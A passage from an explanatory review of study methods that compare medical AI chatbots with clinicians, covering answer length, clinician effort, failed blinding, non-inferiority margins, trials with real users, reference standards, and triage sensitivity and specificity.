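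Mwaniki and colleagues say in their discussion that they did not design the two tasks to be equivalent. They warn that higher scores are not evidence of better clinical performance in practice, and that the clinicians' lower scores may partly reflect sensible adaptation to scarce resources. They are less careful in their abstract, where they conclude that the models' answers were "more accurate, safer and more structured".

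### Length and style

In all three studies, the model's answers were longer than the clinicians'. Researchers have tried several ways to separate a bias towards long answers from the value of the extra content.

When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physician replies longer than the median, raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of judgements. For the longest quarter of physician replies, the figure fell to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%). However, the shortest replies in that quarter had only 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so most of the comparisons were still between a shorter and a longer answer. Physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care, so this analysis does not isolate the effect of length.

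Another method is to limit the length of the chatbot's answers. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) gave three chatbots 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told them to keep each answer to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. GPT-3.5 averaged 136 words, GPT-4 averaged 140, and Claude averaged 198. Oncology specialists still rated all three chatbots' answers above the physicians' for quality and empathy.

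The lead was smaller than in the earlier study, which had used GPT-3.5 without a word limit:

| GPT-3.5's lead over physicians, in points | No word limit (Ayers) | Limit of 125 words (Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Empathy | 1.50 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues scored medical accuracy separately. GPT-3.5's lead of 0.15 points on that measure was not statistically significant, but the larger leads of GPT-4 and Claude were. Length could explain much of ChatGPT's advantage in the first study, but the two studies also used different questions and raters, and the physicians in the second wrote more than twice as much as those in the first.

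In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) matched length more closely by asking ChatGPT to answer each of ten patient questions in about as many words as the healthcare provider had used. A single word limit for all questions matches only the average length, so a 20-word reply can still be compared with a 125-word one.

Researchers can also adjust for length statistically. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians chose between answers from different models, and the answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But once the researchers accounted for other style features, such as bold text and lists, length had no clear effect on the models' ratings. Adjustment works best when both sources produce some short and some long answers. In Ayers and colleagues' study the lengths barely overlapped, so adjustment would have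 required extrapolating how raters would judge a 200-word reply from a physician.

Making the answers equally long does not always make the comparison fairer, because some replies are too short. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4, so patients found the physicians too brief and the model slightly wordy. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* reports that satisfaction rose with the length of clinicians' replies but had no significant link with the length of the AI's. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Both results fit the idea that extra length helps until an answer covers what the patient needs, and does little after that.

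### Effort and the choice of clinicians' answers

The Reddit physicians in Ayers and colleagues' study were unpaid and had no duty to the people they answered. In a published letter about the study, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) add that the physicians wrote in the style of a social network while ChatGPT did not. They suggest that telling the chatbot to respond like a Reddit user would have made the comparison fairer.

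*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. It used 70 questions that clinicians, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to the centre in 2023. Staff there draft an answer and a senior physician approves it, which in the researchers' experience typically takes 30 to 120 minutes. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same questions in German.

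Three raters preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. The median quality score was 5 out of 5 for the physicians and 2 for the chatbot. Depending on the rater, 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers contained factual errors, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians'. One of the chatbot's answers described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

| Study | Source of the clinicians' answers | Clinicians' length | Model's length | Higher ratings |
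|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteers' forum replies | 52 words | 211 words | Model |
| Singhal and colleagues | Written for the study, no time limit | 338 characters | 794 characters | Model, for 8 of 9 qualities |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Written for the study, 10–15 minutes each | 100 words | 377–1,015 words | Models, in 9 of 11 areas |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Drug information centre, about 30–120 minutes each | 77 words | 186 words | Physicians |

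The Hannover physicians' answers were rated higher than the chatbot's despite being shorter, so length alone doesn't decide these comparisons. Ayers and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and used the same five-point quality scale, but in their study the chatbot did better. One likely reason for the difference is how much effort the physicians made. The Hannover questions were also harder and in German, and almost all concerned a specific patient's medicines.

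Effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study in which raters judged GPT-3.5 at least as good as physicians on 39 of 49 questions to a similar service, and GPT-4 on 48 of 49. Those raters knew which answers came from the chatbot and were not independent of the study.

A model also ranked above physicians in *MedBot vs RealDoc*, which took the physicians' answers from an advice service for patients with rare diseases rather than a public forum. Raters ranked GPT-4's answers above the physicians' for correctness, comprehensibility, relevance and empathy. They ranked answers from BioMistral 7B, a much smaller medical model, below the physicians' for correctness and comprehensibility, so they did not simply prefer machine-written text.

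Researchers still compare models with Reddit replies, even though the models are now much stronger. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared replies from Reddit users labelled as physicians with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least 45% of the ratings for the Reddit replies were negative in nine of ten areas, so a model can beat them without being very good.

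Unequal effort can make a comparison unfair, depending on what the researchers want to know. If patients would otherwise get a two-line reply from a busy doctor, a two-line reply is the right comparison, and a chatbot that does better may be useful. If the researchers want to know whether the model has better medical judgement than doctors, the doctors need enough time and a reason to try. Researchers can't answer both questions with one set of clinician answers, but they could collect a quick answer and a careful one from each clinician.

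An average also doesn't show how much clinicians differ. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, an AI system averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58, but the clinicians' scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.90 against 0.57. Some of the clinicians' answers may have been as good as the system's, and a patient who knows a good doctor might gain little by switching to the system.

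### The questions a doctor would have asked

These comparisons usually use one message and one reply, so doctors can't ask about symptoms, medicines and earlier illnesses before they advise, as they normally would. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the computing professor Martyn Thomas noted that neither ChatGPT nor the Reddit physicians had the patient's history. Lacking it probably hurt the physicians more, because they normally rely on it. A physician who replied with a question could also lose marks for completeness, even if asking was the safer response.

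Li, Yang and colleagues tested how well models ask questions by having them take a medical history from a simulated patient. None of the nine models they scored reached 60 out of 100, and the best did worse than the least experienced GPs. The same models had generally scored higher than GPs on multiple-choice questions. Newer models may ask better questions, but a study that examines only a single reply from each model can't show whether they do.

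The difference between chatbots and clinicians can also depend on the kind of question, so a study that asks only one kind may miss it. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's answers to messages from people with cancer. When the message asked for general education, the patients judged the answer mostly or fully complete in 33% of ratings for physicians and 32% for the chatbot. When it concerned a medical decision, the figures were 45% for physicians and 15% for the chatbot.

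### Raters who recognise the source

Raters can often tell a chatbot's answer from a clinician's even after researchers have removed the obvious clues. A chatbot may write four times as much, organise everything into lists and make no spelling mistakes. In Hannover, the three raters correctly identified at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that blinding failed and that the raters' attitudes to AI may have affected their scores. Mwaniki and colleagues also suspect that some of their raters guessed the source.

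Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can change their ratings considerably. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a study that showed a large group of online participants answers from Reddit physicians and ChatGPT, and varied the stated author. Participants rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, and the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's answers that they believed came from a physician. Raters with the same bias would give lower ratings to answers they recognised as a chatbot's, which could make the chatbot's lead look too small. Raters who are enthusiastic about AI would have the opposite effect.

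Researchers can check their blinding by asking raters to guess the author of each answer, as *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* did. With one human and one AI answer in each pair, raters who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. Readers can use the result to judge how far to trust a claim of blinding, though the check can't repair blinding that failed. It works best after the scoring, because raters who know they will have to guess may look for clues.

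### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "as good as"

A study that finds no statistically significant difference between a chatbot and clinicians has not shown that the chatbot is as good as they are, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and in a small study even a large difference may not produce surprising data. The chatbot and the clinicians would then appear equal only because the researchers asked too few questions.

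Researchers can run a non-inferiority test to show that a chatbot is not unacceptably worse than clinicians. Before collecting data, they set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. If clinicians answer 90% of questions correctly and the margin is 5 percentage points, the chatbot must score above 85%. The researchers then calculate a confidence interval for the chatbot's score minus the clinicians' score. They can call the chatbot non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above −5 points, and equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

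These invented results show how the conclusions can differ:

| Chatbot's accuracy minus clinicians' (95% confidence interval, in points) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 to +4 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| −3 to +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | Yes, chatbot worse | Yes | Yes |
| +1 to +9 | Yes, chatbot better | Yes | Not shown |

A paper would report both of the first two rows as "no significant difference", but only the second is evidence that the chatbot is good enough. In the third row, the chatbot is worse, but by less than the researchers had decided to tolerate.

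*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared AI-written and physician-written explanations on end-of-life care. In one analysis, healthcare professionals' empathy ratings of the two differed by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24, p = 0.054). The two would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.3 points but not with a margin of 0.2. The study also included AI drafts that physicians had revised, and these scored higher than either of the other two, a result that a study comparing only AI and physician explanations could not have found.

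*A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that predates LLMs, used a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. Patients judged the chatbot's information satisfactory 3 percentage points more often than the physicians' (95% confidence interval 0 to 7). Even the low end of that interval put the chatbot level with the physicians, so it easily passed. When the 21 questionnaire items were tested separately, only 12 passed. The other nine included items on the causes of the cancer and on the benefits and side effects of treatment. For those nine, the trial could not rule out that the chatbot was worse by more than 10 points, but it did not show that the chatbot was worse.

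The margin has to suit the outcome. A margin of ten points may be acceptable for patients' satisfaction, but for dangerous advice it would allow up to ten more harmful answers per hundred. A narrow margin also requires more questions, because the confidence interval has to be narrow too. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper on the MedEvalArena benchmark, states that its comparison with physicians on 90 questions was too small to establish superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. Chen, Parsa and colleagues call their cancer study an "equivalence" study but report only tests for differences.

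### A review of 20 comparisons

Jacobs and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that compared models with healthcare professionals or clinical guidelines in answering patients' questions. They conclude that 12 favoured the model, 6 had mixed results and 2 favoured the professionals. Because some comparisons were with guidelines, the model did not necessarily outperform clinicians in all 12 studies. When a model is compared only with a guideline, no clinician answers the same questions, and a clinician might have agreed with the guideline more often than the model did.

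The review rates none of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias. One author assigned the ratings using ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies of treatments and other interventions. All 20 studies received a low-risk rating in the part of the tool that covers confounding, which occurs when groups differ in some way other than the one being studied and this affects the result. Jacobs and colleagues explain that questions put to a model usually don't drop out of a study or interact with other things.

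That reasoning is unconvincing. Dropout is a problem of missing data, not confounding. Even when clinicians and chatbots answer the same questions, their answers can differ in length, layout and the time spent on them, all of which can affect a rater's score. Such confounding is a serious possibility when a study compares short clinician replies with long chatbot answers. A low-risk rating for every study suggests that the reviewer did not assess confounding.

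Jacobs and colleagues also suggest that the studies with the lowest risk of bias favoured models more often. They say that six of those nine studies favoured models, which would leave six of the other 11. But their own list of the 12 favourable studies includes only five of the nine. By that list, the proportions are 5 of 9 (56%) and 7 of 11 (64%), which reverses the pattern. Neither difference means much with so few studies.

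Combining studies does not remove a bias they share. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, found that AI answers scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy, a large difference. The paper calls the consistency of the results remarkable and suggests that one reason may be that time and exhaustion limit clinicians more than models. If the clinicians in most of the studies were short of time, their answers would consistently score lower for empathy, even if they could have written better ones with more time.

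## Tests in which people use the chatbot

A chatbot that answers medical questions well helps patients only if they give it the right details, understand its reply and act on it. Some researchers therefore score people's decisions instead of the chatbot's answers. They randomly assign some participants to use a chatbot and others to use whatever they would normally use, then compare the groups' scores. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the chatbot.

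These tests may measure the diagnosis a participant names, the care they choose, or their health some weeks later. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behavior. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that surveys and experiments on checking symptoms with chatbots relied largely on people's intentions and seldom observed whether people followed the advice or saw a doctor.

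### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about common conditions and revised them until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each vignette might indicate, and their combined lists became the reference standard for the diagnosis. The vignettes included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what mattered.

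The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use any source they would use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants each read one or two vignettes, and for each one they chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. This gave 600 responses per group.

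Bean and colleagues also gave the full vignettes directly to the models, with the same two questions.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
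| Participant chose the right care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of up to about 48% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The margin of error for each comparison with the control group is about 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

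The significance tests treat the 600 responses in each group as independent, although most participants gave two. Treating them as independent can't explain a difference between groups as large as the one in naming conditions.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that lists many possibilities is more likely to match than a person who lists one or two. This problem doesn't affect the choice of care, since each answer is a single option. The gap was smaller for that choice, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time on average.

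### Where the exchange failed

The table shows that relevant conditions were missed at two stages. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of the models' answers to the full vignettes. Participants then often left it out of their final answer, which was the larger of the two losses.

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been relevant about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at identifying the relevant ones.

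To learn why relevant conditions were often not mentioned, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message lacked information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

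The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants whose vignette described bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but they note that only one of the two messages mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly.

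*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the ready-made cases in most tests and what patients actually say. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A vignette gives the model this history, including details that a doctor would normally have to ask about.

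### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes

Trials with people are expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They selected 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the vignettes. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some topics had few exam questions, such as 6 for tinnitus and 10 for bleeding around the brain, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

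The other substitute was a simulated patient played by GPT-4o. The model received a vignette and had to consult one of the three models in everyday language, without inventing symptoms. It then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and vignette, 300 in total.

Simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right care in 57.3%. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

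A simulation that overstates success could still be useful if it showed which vignettes people find hard. This one did so only weakly for the choice of care, where people scored about 2 to 3 points higher on vignettes on which simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, people's scores were unrelated to those of simulated patients.

One reason may be that a model playing a patient reads the vignette carefully and passes on most of it, whereas people leave things out. A newer model with better instructions might imitate people more closely, but researchers would have to check this against real users. Some studies still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), for example, tested a tool that assesses how urgently emergency patients need care. GPT-5.2 ran the tool, played the patients and graded the results. Using one model in all three roles adds the risk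 that the grader will overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

### Clinicians with and without a model

An early trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave little sign that clinicians use a model better than the public does, although clinicians know which symptoms matter. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians did not benefit more.

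A larger trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found a clearer benefit on a different task, deciding how to manage patients. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through five written cases, weighing tests, treatments and risks. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Experts had agreed on the scoring criteria in advance.

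According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra thinking time may explain some of the improvement.

Training physicians to use LLMs may also affect their scores. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports a trial by its researchers in which 58 physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4o. The mean score was 71% with the model and 43% without it. A preprint that appears to describe the same trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, says the physicians had first been trained to use LLMs. But the model, cases and physicians differed from those in Goh and colleagues' trial, so comparing the two trials can't show how much the training helped.

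The control group determines what such a trial can show. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians first answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer and could revise their own. No group used guidelines or a search engine instead of the model. The paper acknowledges that this design can't separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of decision support in general.

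Keeping AI out of the control group is also getting harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) addresses this in a physician study added after its first release. In April 2026, 101 physicians each worked on two cases without AI tools, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Since every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians should largely cancel out.

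### Studies in live care

A trial with real patients can measure whether they get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read the notes they entered during each consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they were free to ignore. The other 51 used the same records system without the AI feature.

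The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know each patient's group judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

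The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. A likely reason is that the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. Adjusting for this is sensible, but any sign of a benefit then depends on the statistical model.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death.

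Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinical officers had the AI feature. Judged by the notes alone, the feature would have looked clearly successful. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the ratings may partly reflect the model's writing and not the officers' own reasoning.

As in the Oxford study, users often did not follow sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Of the 1,000, the clinical officers followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and disregarded 232.

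Other live trials measure how efficiently care is delivered. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 hospital visits in China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients or their companions used a chatbot that took a medical history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The chatbot saved specialists time, but users also spent about 3.5 minutes with it. Specialists rated its reports much more useful than the control reports, which is unsurprising because the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex.

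### What these designs cost

Trials with users are still uncommon. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical systems that look up documents before answering. Only 17 tested a system prospectively, in clinical workflows or in actual use. Such tests require recruitment, consent and usually ethical approval, and technical failures can disrupt them. In the Oxford study, models failed to respond to some participants, and the researchers had to replace 98 people.

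Having volunteers act out vignettes avoids putting patients at risk but makes the test less realistic. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, and nobody had to make a decision while frightened or in pain. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse. They may be more motivated and can say exactly where it hurts, whereas a volunteer knows only what the vignette mentions. But patients also have to notice their symptoms and put them into words without a written description.

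Models change faster than researchers can finish trials. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues raised this problem in *Large language models in medicine* (2024), when only 5 of the 27 registered trials they found had published results. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. But the researchers published their vignettes and conversations, so others can repeat the trial with newer models.

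To find out whether people now get more from newer models, researchers would have to give people those models and score their decisions again. Better model scores alone would not show that the gap between models and their users has narrowed, and the scores don't always improve. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested versions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 on real cases, without users, and found that average accuracy stayed about the same. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 recommended medical care in every case that needed it, but it recommended self-care in only 1% of the cases where that was enough.

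## Judging answers as right or wrong

Researchers usually report direct judgements as a percentage, such as the share of answers that were correct. Carl and colleagues found that 8 of the 34 cancer studies they reviewed graded answers as right or wrong, the second most common method after Likert scales. Readers can understand "90% correct" without seeing the scoring sheet, but a mean of 3.7 out of 5 is hard to interpret without it. Percentages can be harder to compare between studies than they seem. Carl and colleagues counted 26 different terms for correctness, and two studies that use the same term may still count different things.

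### From verdicts to percentages

Marking against an exam key takes the least judgement. A computer compares the option the model chose with the option in the key, and accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions. Researchers still have to decide how to count questions the model didn't answer. In one early study in Carl and colleagues' review, Bard answered only about 32 (53%) of 60 questions about cancer immunotherapy. If 28 of those answers had been right, its accuracy would have been 88% on the questions it answered but 47% on all 60.

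A rater has to decide whether a free-text answer as a whole counts as correct. A long answer may contain twenty statements, so raters need a rule for when nineteen are true and one is false.

Agreement with a guideline or tumour board depends on what the researchers count. If a board recommends surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy and hormone treatment for every patient, and the model always names three of the four, it agrees with the board on 75% of treatments but on none of the complete plans. In the 2023 study that tried four wordings of a cancer question, every answer that recommended treatment included at least one option from the guidelines, but 34.3% also included one that did not follow them. These answers would score 100% if one guideline option were enough, but about 66% if any option that did not follow the guidelines made an answer wrong.

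### What counts as the correct answer

Researchers mark an answer incorrect when it differs from their reference standard, so errors in the standard lead to scoring errors. Huo and colleagues recorded the standards used in 137 early studies.

| Reference standard | Studies |
|---|---|
| Investigators' judgement, without a cited source | 89 |
| Clinical guidelines | 21 |
| Not reported | 14 |
| Panel of investigators | 3 |
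| Original research article | 3 |
| Online clinical reference work | 2 |
| Textbook | 1 |
| Organisation's website | 1 |

**Exam keys** are quick to apply, and everyone who marks an answer with the same key will give it the same score. But examiners make mistakes, and an old key doesn't change when medical advice does, so a model that recommends the current treatment can lose a mark. A key also doesn't show how to mark a reasonable answer that isn't among the options. Mistakes in the key matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong for 10 of 200 questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%, while a model that has memorised the key will score 100%.

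**Guidelines** give researchers a standard that readers can check themselves. Guidelines go out of date, though, and researchers have to choose which edition to use. The study of four wordings used the 2021 edition. This was fair to a model trained on older text, but it meant the study didn't test whether the advice was right for a patient in 2023.

Guidelines can also disagree. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, used 44 questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency, a subject on which thresholds and supplement advice vary between regions. Where guidelines differed, the raters looked for cautious advice that acknowledged the uncertainty, not for a particular number. This avoids penalising a chatbot for following another country's guideline, but it leaves more to the raters' judgement. When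 guidelines did not answer a question in their bacterial vaginosis study, Miao and colleagues used other sources, such as reviews and patient-education material.

**Panels** can settle questions that guidelines don't cover. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used 150 respiratory questions and had a panel of five clinicians write a standard for each. Each standard listed the essential points and warning signs, and allowed any reasonable level of urgency. The researchers dropped 10 candidate questions because the panel could not establish a stable standard for them. This made the scoring fairer, but the results don't cover such questions, which patients will still ask.

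When a panel decides which answers are correct, another panel might decide differently. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. Three physicians used guidelines and their own expertise to assign 60 vignettes to four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels as correct.

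Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, later tested six other models on the same vignettes. A physician on their team reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose a triage level within the original study's accepted range for only 6 of them. This shows that a competent doctor can disagree with the original standard, but not how often the standard is wrong, because the researchers had deliberately looked for difficult answers.

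**A rater's own opinion** is the easiest standard to use and can cover any question. But it isn't something readers can look up, so when a rater marks an answer wrong, readers can't tell whether the model was wrong or the rater was out of date. A confident, well-written answer may also persuade a rater who hadn't decided beforehand what a good answer should contain. Researchers can reduce that risk by having clinicians write down the expected answer before anyone sees the chatbots' answers.

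### Sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy counts every error equally, even when one kind of error is much worse than another. If a model has to decide who needs hospital admission, its sensitivity is the share of patients needing admission whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of the other patients whom it classifies as not needing admission.

Gebrael, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Triage Efficiency and Accuracy in Emergency Rooms*, tested GPT-4 on the 56 emergency patients with prostate cancer mentioned earlier. Physicians had admitted 23 of them and discharged 33. GPT-4 recommended admission for 22 of the 23 and discharge for 6 of the 33:

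sensitivity = 22 / 23 = 95.7%

specificity = 6 / 33 = 18.2%

accuracy = (22 + 6) / 56 = 50%

GPT-4 recommended admission for 48 of the 56 patients, so its accuracy of 50% does not mean that it was guessing. It missed very few of the patients whom the physicians had admitted, but it would also have admitted many whom they had sent home. Discharging everyone would have been more accurate, at 59%, but far more dangerous.

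The reference standard was what the physicians had decided. If they discharged a patient who got worse the next day, GPT-4's advice to admit that patient would still count as an error.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors change. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, an early study, tested ChatGPT twice on sorting 150 patient messages to kidney specialists by urgency. ChatGPT sorted 140 correctly each time. It recognised 46 of the 50 emergencies in the first round and 49 in the second, but made more mistakes on non-urgent messages in the second round.

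Two systems with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often their errors are unsafe. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, another early study, compared ChatGPT with the symptom checker Ada on 37 emergency patients. Ada agreed with the physicians on 23 patients, and ChatGPT using GPT-3.5 agreed on 22. But only 5 of Ada's 14 disagreements were unsafe, compared with all 15 of GPT-3.5's.

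With more than two levels of urgency, researchers can report accuracy for each level. These are Ramaswamy and colleagues' results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, each of which they tested in 16 versions:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
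| Emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

Overall accuracy was 66%, but that figure depends on the mix of vignettes. If the tool performed the same way for a group with mostly minor complaints, its accuracy would be closer to 35%. The overall figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. When the tool was wrong at the lowest level, it always recommended too much care, and when it was wrong at the highest level, it always recommended too little.

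Researchers can measure the direction of an error by numbering the urgency levels and subtracting the correct level from the model's. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes this method. A negative result means that the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. The average difference can mislead because an answer two levels too high cancels out one two levels too low, so the study also uses the size of each error without its sign. Its main measure is the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent, which is 100% minus the sensitivity for emergencies.

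### How precise a percentage is

A model's score on a few questions is an estimate of its accuracy on all questions of that kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the estimate. If researchers drew many samples of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The simplest formula, for a proportion p of n answers, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works poorly for small samples and for results near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 18 of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

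(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

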